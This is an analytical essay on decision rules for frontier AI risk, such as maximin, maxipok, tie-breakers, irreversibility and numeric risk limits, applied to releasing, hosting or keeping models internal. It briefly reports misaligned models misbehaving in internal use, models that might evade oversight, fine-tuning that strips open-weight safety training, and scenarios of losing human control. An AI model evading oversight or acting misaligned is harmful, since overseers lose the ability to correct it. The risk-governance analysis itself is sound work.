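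OpenAI faced a choice much like the one between releases A and B with its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company announced in September that it would release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. The company said this was because the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A developer can make that decision without estimating the probability of an incident under either plan, because it only has to think that the dangerous ability is safer when fewer people can use it.

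Some experts have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10 per cent (CBS News, 2026), and The Straits Times (2026) gives the period as the next decade. For the broader risk of horrific harm, Sunstein would not choose between 10 and 60 per cent. But these figures concern AI as a whole, so they can't show whether one release of one model is safer than another. Two experts could agree on the total risk and disagree about whether vetting customers reduces it, or the reverse.

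### Is internal use safer than release?

By late 2026, some developers were considering a third plan, keeping their strongest models for internal use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some people at the companies and in the wider field are debating whether to keep future models internal, and others want to stop training new ones. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training.

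Internal use clearly makes misuse less likely. Criminals and hostile governments can't send requests to a model they can't access, although they could still try to steal it or recruit an employee.

The advantage is less clear if the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. A company's internal models may write its code and work with its most sensitive systems. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses Model 2, which it has no plans to release, heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic rates catastrophic harm from external use as "unlikely compared with internal usage" when the cause is misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appears only in certain situations. This is the kind of comparative judgement the tie-breaker needs, but it covers only some causes of catastrophe.

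Even if internal use is the greater danger, releasing the model would not necessarily be safer, because a company that releases a model will normally keep using it internally. If its internal use would be the same either way, anything that could go wrong under the internal-only plan could also go wrong under release, so keeping the model internal would be at least as safe.

The nesting fails if the decision changes how the company uses the model. A company that doesn't have to make a model safe enough for the public might give it more freedom internally, or build on it for longer before anyone outside notices a fault. Some regulation has begun to cover internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet Californian and European rules, covers it in some cases where a model might evade oversight. A company that wants to argue that internal use is safer could remove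 one of the main reasons to doubt the comparison by committing to the same limits and monitoring it would apply after a release.

Deployment simulation could provide some evidence about the danger of internal use. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, using a second AI model to imitate the results of each action so that the model under test couldn't damage real systems. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most of the categories it measured. A similar comparison between internal and public use would show where misbehaviour was more frequent, but the company would still have to judge how much damage each kind could do. One bad action by a model with access to the company's own systems may matter more than thousands of bad answers to the public.

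## What if every option could end in human extinction?

A company could lose control of its strongest model even if it only uses the model internally. If it never trains the model, humanity is still exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other companies' AI. If extinction is possible under every option and no outcome is worse, every option has the same worst payoff. Maximin then ranks all the options equally, so the choice depends entirely on the tie-breaker.

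### Bostrom's argument against maximin

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this problem in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Nobody can remove every risk of extinction. Bostrom's example is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical process that could have started in a distant galaxy long ago and would destroy Earth when it arrived. Someone who follows maximin therefore has to choose whatever would be best if extinction were certain. Bostrom says this implies that we should all start "partying as if there were no tomorrow", which he finds implausible. Gardiner's condition that threats be realistic might exclude vacuum collapse, but it wouldn't exclude nuclear war.

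Strictly speaking, the party isn't a way of breaking a tie. It wins because extinction after a good party is very slightly better than extinction without one. Suppose people can spend the next decade either reducing the risk of extinction or enjoying themselves (the figures are invented):

| | Probability of extinction | Payoff if extinction comes | Payoff if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
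| Reduce the risk | 1% | −1,000 | +10 |
| Party | 5% | −999 | +10 |

Maximin picks the party because its worst payoff, −999, is higher than −1,000, so the probability tie-breaker doesn't apply. If the party's value is too small to count next to extinction, both worst payoffs are −1,000, and the tie-breaker picks reducing the risk.

The tie-breaker therefore works as a reply to Bostrom only for people who give all extinctions the same score. Others face the earlier problem of worst payoffs that differ by a hundredth of a point. That problem would come up constantly here, because one option will nearly always make humanity's last days slightly better than the others would.

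### Maxipok

Bostrom's alternative is *maxipok*, the rule of maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Maxipok works like Roy's safety-first rule with the disaster level set at existential catastrophe. It compares probabilities without first checking whether the worst payoffs tie, so it rules out the party however anyone scores it.

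Bostrom gives this one probability so much weight because of how many people could live in the future. If Earth supported a billion people at a time for another billion years, there would be about 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the probability of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation.

Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb for people who want to do good impartially, and accepted that there are other moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe. Someone who gives more weight to people alive today could reach very different conclusions, as Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows. The paper compares launching superintelligent AI now with never launching it, and stresses that neither choice is free of risk. Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and would have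 1,400 if it went well, but launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching raises their life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If success would bring only 60 years, the limit falls to one third. Maxipok would reject the launch if it made existential catastrophe even slightly more probable. But Bostrom leaves future generations out of this calculation, and for anyone who counts them, extinction costs far more than the remaining years of people now alive.

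### A safer future that is worth less

Even someone who cares about the whole future can have reason to reject maxipok. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi divide the value of an action into two parts. Let P(x) be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes action x, and K(x) the expected value of the future if they do avoid it. P(b) and K(b) are the same quantities for a baseline in which the person wastes their time or money. If a future after a catastrophe is worth 0, the gain from x is

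(P(x) − P(b)) × K(b) + P(x) × (K(x) − K(b)).

The first term is the action's *existential impact*, the gain from making survival more likely. The second is its *trajectory impact*, the gain from making the future better if humanity survives. Under maxipok, only existential impact counts.

MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would reduce cultural and moral diversity and make authoritarian control permanent, which would lower the value of civilisation at all later times by 5 per cent.

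| | Probability of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 99% | 1 | 0.99 |
| World government | 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The world government has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05, so it makes the future worse by 0.04 overall. Under Maxipok, we should choose it anyway. Because it would cause a 5 per cent loss of value, the government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5 per cent.

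As the table stands, maximin also favours the world government, because that option has no chance of extinction. But suppose causes other than bioterrorism add an independent 10 per cent risk of extinction under both options. The probability of survival is then 89.1 per cent without the government and 90 per cent with it, and the expected values are 0.891 and 0.855 respectively. Both options can now end in extinction, so they tie under maximin, and the probability tie-breaker favours the world government despite its lower expected value. The objection to maxipok therefore applies to the tie-breaker too.

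### When maxipok would give the right answer

Maxipok would be a good guide if the future were almost certain to be either very good or nearly worthless, and nobody could make it turn out somewhere in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this *Dichotomy*. If it holds, no world government could permanently lower the value of the future by 5 per cent, and the only way to do much good is to make a very good future more likely. Bostrom had already acknowledged that the concept of existential risk is less useful if likely futures vary continuously from bad to good.

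One argument for Dichotomy, which Bostrom has suggested, is that any civilisation that is good enough will gradually improve until it is close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid finding out.

Another argument is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be, so most societies that survive will get close to it. But even then, there is probably no limit to how bad a future can be, because a world full of suffering can always get worse by getting bigger. Bad futures would then be spread over a wide range instead of clustered near zero.

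A third argument is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than nearly all others, so that any future without it is almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi aren't sure whether this is true, but they don't think it would establish Dichotomy. Different groups could divide the resources of space. If the groups that put them to the best use controlled 40 per cent, the future would have about 40 per cent of its possible value. Raising that share to 41 per cent would improve the future without preventing any catastrophe.

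A defender of maxipok could instead say that nothing short of a catastrophe has lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi think advanced AI could change this, because AI systems can copy themselves exactly and could enforce a constitution indefinitely. They think some values or institutions are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct.

Readers of an online summary of their argument defended maxipok. One pointed out that a rule of thumb can't be true or false and will sometimes give the wrong answer, so it should be judged by whether people do better with it than with another rule they might adopt. Showing that better actions exist doesn't help anyone find them. The same reader suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most permanent changes that predictably make the future worse might destroy more than 90 per cent of its value. Those changes would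 then count as existential catastrophes, and following maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them.

Another reader thought maxipok had a political advantage. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should become permanent.

A third reader questioned the argument about dividing up space. If there were a vast number of groups, the good and bad ones would average out, so most futures in which humanity survived would be about equally valuable, and nobody could do much to change that value.

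These are good reasons to use maxipok when nobody can estimate how a decision would affect the quality of the distant future. They don't apply in the world government example, because decision makers who can see that an option saves 1 per cent of the future and spoils 5 per cent don't need a rule of thumb.

### When "catastrophe" covers different disasters

The definition of existential catastrophe covers very different outcomes. Humanity could die out, a totalitarian regime could rule the world forever, or a misaligned AI could take power and keep some humans alive, which MacAskill and Assadi compare to the way people have conserved giant pandas. Someone who scores all of these the same will see ties between options whose worst outcomes are not equally bad.

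Suppose a developer has two plans, each worth +10 if it succeeds. Plan J could end in painless extinction, and plan K could leave a huge number of people or digital minds in lasting misery. With invented figures:

| | Worst outcome | Payoff | Probability | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan J | Extinction | −100 | 2% | 7.8 |
| Plan K | Lasting mass suffering | −1,000 | 1% | −0.1 |

If the developer's top severity level is simply "catastrophe", the worst payoffs appear to tie, and the tie-breaker picks K because its catastrophe is less probable. If the two catastrophes are scored separately, maximin picks J without a tie-breaker. The coarse label therefore leads the developer to choose K even though its worst outcome is worse than J's, which is the kind of choice maximin was meant to prevent.

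MacAskill and Assadi describe a case in which the future is heading for a civilisation where enormous numbers of beings live long lives of excruciating pain. Someone could create a technology that will either painlessly end civilisation before this begins or make the number of suffering beings ten times as large. Maxipok ranks creating it and not creating it equally, because every possible outcome is an existential catastrophe. Yet MacAskill and Assadi find it fairly plausible that ten times as many suffering beings would be ten times as bad. If so, and if extinction is worth 0, creating the technology would be better only if the probability of the larger number were below 10 per cent.

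More precise scores remove false ties, but plans can still have a real tie at a lower score. Nobody can be sure that plan J has no chance of leading to lasting mass suffering. Suppose the chance is one in a million. Both plans now have a worst payoff of −1,000, and the tie-breaker picks J because one in a million is much less than the other plan's 1 per cent. But it would also pick a plan with a one-in-two-million chance of mass suffering and a 50 per cent chance of extinction over J. When mass suffering has the lowest score, the probability of extinction affects the tie-breaker's choice only if the probabilities of mass suffering are exactly equal.

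### Giving up any benefit for a trillionth

Suppose extinction is the only catastrophe to consider, and its probability is 10 per cent under one plan and one in a trillion lower under another. The tie-breaker requires choosing the second plan, even if only the first would cure every disease.

The probability tie-breaker is absurdly demanding. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, warns that theories which give some reasons infinitely more weight than others run into trouble when probabilities are involved. They may become absurdly demanding or irrelevant to real decisions, or they may produce paradoxes.

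Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory *timid* if it permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. In one of their examples, a mechanism has a 10 per cent chance of being activated, in which case it saves 1,000 people. A new design saves 10,000 but fails 1 per cent of the time, saving only 999. Each further version saves ten times as many people when it works and one fewer when it fails. Every step looks like an improvement, but after 1,000 steps the mechanism saves an astronomical number of people when it works and nobody when it fails.

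The tie-breaker rules out the last step because it raises the probability of saving nobody from 90 to 90.1 per cent. Following the rule would therefore mean giving up nine tenths of an astronomical number of lives to keep a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a single person.

But accepting every such trade leads to the opposite problem. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, then keeps offering new tickets that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades the ticket is for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹. A theory is *reckless* if it recommends giving up a sure thing for such a tiny chance. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must be timid, be reckless, or reject transitivity,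 which requires an option that is better than a second one to be better than anything the second one is better than. Under maximin with the probability tie-breaker, the person refuses every offer. They are sure to live the extra year, but they would also refuse a single trade that had one chance in a trillion of failing.

Expected value theory doesn't always treat a trillionth as trivial either. What a cut of one in a trillion in this century's risk of extinction is worth depends on how much future there is to lose:

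| Assumption about the future | Life-years at stake | Expected gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people, with a 20% risk of extinction in every century | 5 × 10¹² | 5 life-years |
| 10 billion people, with a 1% risk in every century | 10¹⁴ | 100 life-years |
| 10 billion people for a million years, with no later risk | 10¹⁶ | 10,000 life-years |
| 1 billion people for a billion years, with no later risk | 10¹⁸ | 1 million life-years |
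| 10⁵² lives of 100 years each | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁴² life-years |

The last row uses Bostrom's estimate of how many lives, mostly digital, an interstellar civilisation could support. If that estimate has any real chance of being right, expected value theory also implies giving up almost any present benefit for the trillionth.

The first two rows reflect an objection in Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). Calculations of this kind often ignore *background risk*, the danger from everything that the proposed action doesn't affect. If humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction in every century and survives this one, it can expect to last only about four more.

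Thorstad also points out that Bostrom's cut of a millionth of a percentage point is much larger than it sounds. Bostrom's calculation requires a 10⁻⁸ increase in the chance that humanity survives for a billion years. For that chance to reach even 10⁻⁸, the average risk would have to be below about two in a million per century, far less than the 15 to 20 per cent that many researchers estimate for this century. A reduction that lasts only one century achieves much less.

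### Can we ignore very small probabilities?

One way to stop tiny probabilities from dominating decisions is to treat them as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this approach in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people who always maximise expected utility will sometimes take gambles that almost certainly leave them "poor and on death's door".

Ignoring tiny probabilities is a problem because almost any large risk can be divided into small ones. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* considers someone who treats every possible moment of extinction as a separate outcome. If a 10 per cent risk is spread evenly over a century, the probability of extinction in any given second is about 3 in 100 billion. A person who ignores everything below one in a billion would ignore the whole 10 per cent, which "would be mad". Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision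 theory* that any theory that ignores improbable states depends in this way on how people divide up the possibilities. Leximin has a similar weakness.

*Tail discounting* avoids this by grouping outcomes by how good or bad they are. The decision-maker picks a threshold, such as one in 100,000, and sets aside a payoff if the probability of that payoff *or anything worse* is below the threshold. They do the same for the best payoffs, and use the payoffs they set aside only to break ties. Splitting extinction into a separate outcome for each second makes no difference, because the combined probability is still 10 per cent.

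But tail discounting is also odd, because a separate danger can determine whether a small risk counts. Suppose extinction has a probability of one in a million. If nothing worse could happen, the rule ignores extinction. If there is also a one-in-1,000 chance of lasting mass suffering, the probability of extinction or worse is above the threshold, so extinction counts in full. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) finds similar problems with other attempts to limit the influence of tiny probabilities. Some of these attempts make today's choices depend on events that nobody can affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

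With either method, the tie-breaker would still favour giving up a cure for every disease to reduce a 10 per cent risk of extinction by a trillionth. Both plans have about a 10 per cent probability of extinction, which is far too high to ignore, and only the difference between them is tiny. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nearly all practical cases are like this. A vote very slightly raises a candidate's already moderate chance of winning, rather than turning certain defeat into a tiny chance. Likewise, if someone working to prevent extinction stopped, extinction would be neither certain nor impossible.

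The developer would therefore have to ignore small *differences* in probability, as the priority heuristic does. That can make preferences circular, as it did with Tversky's gambles. Tarsney proves more generally that no one can always refuse to give up a sure gain for an arbitrarily small shift in probability while also accepting three principles: preferences are never circular, a very weak form of dominance holds, and for any outcome, a better one and a worse one are possible.

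Tarsney recommends a middle position, which allows a rational person to have no preference in such cases. A developer could take this view of two plans whose estimated risks of extinction differ by a trillionth, far less than the likely error in the estimates. It would say that it can't rank the plans, not that they are equally good. This avoids a cycle as long as the developer doesn't then let other benefits settle each close comparison. If it did, many small increases in risk, each accepted for some benefit, could add up to an increase that it would never have accepted in a single step.

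## Why do irreversible harm and repeated exposure change the answer?

Small risks also add up when a developer takes the same risk many times. If release A has a 1 per cent probability of a severe incident and release B has 4 per cent, those figures describe a single deployment. If each of n deployments has an independent probability q of causing an incident, the probability of at least one incident is

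1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Number of deployments | Release A (1% each) | Release B (4% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 33.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 98.3% |

A is safer in every row, so the probability tie-breaker always picks it. But a developer who applies the rule separately to each of a hundred deployments will pick A every time and face a 63 per cent chance of disaster overall. The developer might have refused the whole series if it had looked at that figure first.

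The two plans may also involve different numbers of deployments. Suppose the developer would release only ten models to everyone, but vetting customers makes it confident enough to release a hundred. The total risk is then 63 per cent with vetting and 34 per cent without, even though each vetted release is safer.

These totals assume that the deployments are independent. Suppose instead that B's 4 per cent is the probability of a flaw that all hundred deployments would share and that causes an incident in the first one. B's total risk is then 4 per cent, whether there is one deployment or a hundred. If A's risk arises afresh each time, for example because every deployment brings in new customers, whose employees may be dishonest, its total is still 63 per cent. A is then safer than B for one deployment but far more dangerous for a hundred.

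Developers often assess a model's *marginal risk*, meaning how much it changes risk relative to a baseline such as an earlier model or a competitor's. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that total risk can rise unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. If each new model adds half a percentage point to the yearly risk of an incident, no single increase looks alarming, but ten models add five points.

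### How the time span can reverse the choice

Suppose a developer can choose between a release that it can never take back and one that it can change or withdraw. The irrevocable release has a 2 per cent probability of a severe incident every year. The revocable one has a 3 per cent probability in the first year, perhaps because it reaches more people sooner. The developer then repairs the faults that have come to light, and the probability falls to 0.5 per cent a year. With these invented figures, the probability of at least one incident is:

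| Period | Irrevocable release | Revocable release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 years | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| 5 years | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 10 years | 18.3% | 7.3% |

Over the full decade, the risk is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ for the irrevocable release and 1 − 0.97 × 0.995⁹ for the revocable one. Under the tie-breaker, the developer chooses the irrevocable release if it looks one year ahead, and the revocable release if it looks two or more years ahead. Even modest repairs are enough, since over ten years the revocable release is safer as long as its risk after the first year stays below about 1.9 per cent a year.

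A short horizon can therefore mislead a regulator too. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes basing regulation on forecasts from AI systems that have access to developers' code and research notes. The systems would estimate the probability of events such as a biological disaster over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. These forecasts could give early warning of immediate danger. But if the risk in the example is spread evenly through each year, the irrevocable release looks safer at all four horizons.

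An irrevocable release has no end date, so it is hard to say how many years of risk to count. At a constant risk of 2 per cent a year, an incident becomes more likely than not within 35 years. A constant rate may be too pessimistic for an AI model, since people stop using old models and defences against them improve. Still, the developer should count the risk for as long as the release could cause harm, which may be much longer than the product is on sale.

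### Published weights and hosted access

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of an irrevocable release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of release options, from keeping a model entirely private, to giving users access to it on the developer's own computers, to letting anyone download it. A developer that hosts its model can watch for misuse, close accounts, repair or withdraw the model, and still publish the weights later. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall every copy or make sure that every copy gets safety updates (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025).

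Built-in safeguards offer limited protection once a model's weights are published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. The largest models are expensive to run and modify, which keeps some people from doing this, but one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for others to use. Removing dangerous material from the training data gives longer-lasting protection, because nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned. Even then, a user may be able to supply the missing information.

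Hosted access isn't fully reversible either. Someone may steal the weights, and withdrawing a model doesn't undo the damage it has already done.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, adjust their estimates of expected yearly harm for the form of release. They multiply the harm by 1 if the public can send requests to a hosted model, by less than 1 if access is restricted, and possibly by more than 1 if the weights are public. This accounts for a higher risk in any given year, but not for the fact that the developer can cut off access to a hosted model and can't do so once the weights are public.

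The argument for hosting is weaker if other companies will soon publish similar weights. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Suppose rivals' weights will create the 2 per cent yearly risk from the second year onwards, whatever this developer does, and that a second set of weights adds nothing to it. If the developer publishes, the ten-year risk is still 18.3 per cent. If it hosts the model, the ten-year risk is 22.7 per cent, because the hosted model adds its own risk to that from the rivals' weights. Publishing is then safer over the decade as well as in the first year.

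This reasoning is sound for one developer that really can't influence the others. But if several developers reason this way, each may publish because it expects the rest to, and together they create the risk that each assumed would exist anyway.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

A developer may be able to learn more before it commits. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in work from the same year, showed why this matters for irreversible decisions. The usual example is a piece of wild land, which its owner can leave alone now and build on later, but can't restore after building on it.

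The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights now or host the model for a year first. Suppose publishing is worth 10 a year and hosting 6 a year if the model is harmless, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it has a dangerous ability. Nobody will exploit that ability in the first year, but it will cause a loss of 60 in the second year if the model is still available in either form. The developer finds out at the end of the first year whether the model is dangerous.

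| Plan | First year | Second year if harmless (90%) | Second year if dangerous (10%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | 10 | −60 | 13 |
| Host, then publish in any case | 6 | 10 | −60 | 9 |
| Host, then publish if harmless and withdraw if dangerous | 6 | 10 | 0 | 15 |

Hosting first lets the developer use what it learns, which raises the expected total from 9 to 15. Economists call this gain of 6 the *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The delay is worthwhile because it reduces the first-year total by only 4. A developer that forgets it will learn something compares only the first two plans and publishes at once.

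Hosting first is better only when the developer's check misses fewer than a third of dangerous models. But if the developer gives the disaster the same score under every plan, the tie-breaker favours hosting first even when the check misses 99 per cent of them. The delay then gives up 4 units of value while barely reducing the chance of disaster.

Waiting may not provide the information. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a 2026 model of how firms adopt AI, assumes that a firm that waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about using the technology. A pilot costs more, but the firm learns from it and can still decide later whether to commit. Releasing a model in stages works much like a pilot. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese developer Z.AI, describe how the company released its GLM-5.3 model. Vetted security partners tested it first, wider hosted access followed, and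 Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

A developer can learn things from publishing a model's weights that it can't learn from hosting the model, because outside researchers can examine the weights directly. But if they find a serious flaw, the developer can't recall the copies.

For an all-or-nothing choice like the one in the table, the prospect of learning more never weakens the case for waiting. This doesn't always hold when someone can choose *how much* to commit. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails for people who are very reluctant to accept less now in return for more later.

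*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) builds a precautionary principle on this idea. When a harm would be irreversible, it can make sense to pay a premium to preserve the status quo while more information comes in. In the example, the premium is 4, and the developer should be willing to pay up to 6. Unlike the tie-breaker, the principle therefore limits how large a premium is worth paying.

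The term "irreversible" also needs a definition. Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that every loss is irreversible in the sense that time doesn't run backwards. The word can more usefully mean a loss of flexibility, or the loss of something unique. Publishing a model's weights is an irreversible loss of flexibility, even if no harm ever comes of it. Human extinction would be irreversible in both of these more useful senses.

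### When delay causes the loss

Delay can cause irreversible losses too. A patient who dies while a company is still testing a model won't benefit from a treatment that the model later helps to find. The OECD points out that a policy's benefits and costs may both be irreversible. Money spent on a fishing fleet, for example, is hard to recover if the boats have no other use.

Suppose hosting the model for a year instead of publishing it creates a 5 per cent chance that attackers exploit a hole in hospital software that defenders would have found with the published weights. If that attack also causes a loss of 60, the expected total for hosting first is 12 instead of 15, and publishing now, at 13, becomes the better choice.

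This is a serious problem for any principle that tells people only to avoid irreversible harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration is more modest, since it covers only cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) finds weak versions like this sensible but doubts that the precautionary principle in general points in any helpful direction. If both publishing and waiting could cause irreversible harm, a developer has to compare how bad and how probable the harms are, and consider how much it expects to learn by waiting.

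Whether delay makes a catastrophe less probable depends on where the danger comes from. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses Bostrom's distinction between two kinds of hazard. *State hazard* comes from having a model of a given capability in use, so it grows with every month of use. *Step hazard* comes from advancing to a more capable model and depends on the size of the advance, not on how long it takes. Slowing down therefore adds state hazard and leaves step hazard the same, unless people use the time to make the models safer.

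In Gan's model, safety research makes every later AI system less dangerous. In one scenario, based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the probability of an irreversible loss of human control is 75 per cent if a lab develops AI at full speed. It can fall to 8 per cent if the lab first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development. Customers lose all the value they would have received over the first two years, and 13 per cent of the five-year total. These figures depend heavily on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

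### When both options are too dangerous

A tie-breaker can only rank the options on offer. If the probability of a severe incident is 40 per cent under one release and 50 per cent under the other, the first ranks higher, but that ranking can't establish whether the developer should reject both.

One remedy is to add "release neither" to the list. But if withholding the model is certain to be harmless, maximin picks it even when the risk from a release is one in a billion, so this remedy rules out nearly every release. And if withholding it could end in the same disaster, for example because a rival releases a similar model, all three options tie. The tie-breaker then picks the option least likely to end in disaster, even if disaster is very likely under all of them.

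The other remedy is to set a maximum tolerable probability and reject every option that exceeds it. The developer has to specify whether this limit applies to each deployment or to all of them together. A 2 per cent limit per deployment would allow release A, even though the chance of at least one worst outcome across a hundred independent deployments would be 63 per cent. To keep that combined chance below 2 per cent, the developer would have to keep the probability for each deployment below about 1 in 5,000.

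### Limits in other hazardous industries

The think tank CFG compared AI with the nuclear, aviation, food and pharmaceutical industries and found that government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable in those industries. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains its reasoning in unusual detail. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions. HSE normally rules out an *unacceptable* risk whatever its benefits. People may take a *tolerable* risk for its benefits, but must keep it as low as reasonably practicable. A *broadly acceptable* risk usually needs no further action.

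| Risk | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Death of either | Broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year |
| Accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |

HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 people comes from a decision about a group of industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that the danger was just tolerable after improvements. HSE didn't derive these numbers from a theory of rational choice. It describes them as guidelines to apply with common sense, and most industries do far better than the limits require.

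HSE is stricter about risks that can be avoided at low cost. It advises against most new housing near hazardous chemical plants if the risk of death would be above 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the general limit for the public. Refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs much less than making an existing site safer. By the same logic, a developer should apply its strictest limit before it publishes a model's weights, while it can still keep them private.

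Sometimes HSE finds that no option brings a risk down to a tolerable level. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent cause of cancer, because its physical properties made exposure so hard to control. In such cases the regulator chooses "neither", even if one way of using the substance is safer than another.

Risk still accumulates under these limits. If 100 independent sites each had exactly a 1 in 5,000 yearly risk of an accident killing 50 people, the chance of at least one such accident in 50 years would be 63 per cent. A country may accept that because it can recover from an industrial accident, but that reason would not justify accepting a 63 per cent chance of extinction.

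### Limits proposed for AI

Levy and Perl (2026) write in *Bounding the Black Box* that no major framework for regulating AI puts a number on acceptable risk. They propose that a public authority set a maximum probability of failure, as aviation regulators do, and that developers then use statistical tests to show that a system stays within it. These tests cover errors a system makes when its inputs vary at random, but not deliberate attacks, so they would miss much of the danger from releases A and B.

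Anterola and colleagues cite a review of 12 company safety policies, 9 of which set conditions for halting deployment. Those 9 companies have accepted that the answer may be to release nothing. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider a more direct alternative to capability thresholds, which is to limit the risk itself. In their example, an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Unless such a rule also limited the total, ten systems in a row could each add almost that much.

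Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones, and suspend release for any model in the red zone. They recommend stricter thresholds for models with published weights than for hosted models, because the developer can't add protections once the weights are published. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the only remaining defences are those outside the model.

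The AI Futures Project suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that regulators could require each company to keep the existential risk it poses below 1 per cent a month. Independent assessors with access to the companies would estimate the risk. The group admits that this limit is "enormously high". By comparison, US regulators allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic aircraft failure per flight-hour.

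The AI Futures Project arrived at its monthly limit of 1 per cent by asking what the United States could achieve on its own. In its example, regulation could reduce the 75 per cent risk of full-speed development to about 40 per cent without letting China take the lead. With three companies each at 1 per cent a month, the total risk reaches 40 per cent after about 17 months. The limit is a judgement about what is feasible and doesn't show that anyone should tolerate a 40 per cent risk. It also doesn't cap the total risk, since a single company that stayed at 1 per cent a month for ten years would have a 70 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe.

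If companies set such a limit themselves, most people affected by it would have no say. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), the 166 experts surveyed generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

A strict limit may also be impossible to meet in the time available. In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research. A lab that did only safety research, at the productivity the scenario assumes, would need at least 17 months to close the gap. It could do this even if it had to finish within 30 months to stay ahead of a rival. But if safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no plan could meet both the limit and the deadline, and the regulator would have to relax one of them.
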